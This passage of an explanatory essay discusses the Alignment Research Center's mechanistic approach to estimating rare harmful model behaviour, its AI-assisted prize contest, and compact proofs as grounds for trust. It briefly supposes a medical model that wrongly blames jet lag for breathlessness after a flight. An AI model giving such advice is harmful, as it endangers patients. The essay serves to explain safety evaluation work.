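Many mathematicians found that proof unsatisfying because it established that the theorem was true without giving them an idea they could use elsewhere. The medical program has a similar limitation, because it answers only the question people asked, using their definition of dangerous advice. If developers read that the model blames jet lag whenever someone is breathless after a long flight, a doctor could tell them that this is dangerous, even if their definition had left it out. If they saw only a rate of one in two million, nobody would have a reason to notice the omission. The Alignment Research Center describes its own approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not" interpretability.

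Entrants in ARC's contest may use AI to write their methods, and AIcrowd doesn't require them to understand the code. Of the $100,000 in prizes, $80,000 is for accuracy alone and $20,000 is for the entry whose ideas most advance the research. A method that no person understands could therefore win the top prize. The organisers can still check its answers by running the random networks on huge numbers of inputs. They couldn't do the same for a catastrophe too rare to appear in any sample, so they would need some other reason to trust the method.

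Compact proofs suggest that a person who understood the general argument and the exact claim could trust the result without following the calculation. That might be enough for deciding whether to release a model. People would still have to decide which claims to check, which requires knowing something about how the model works.
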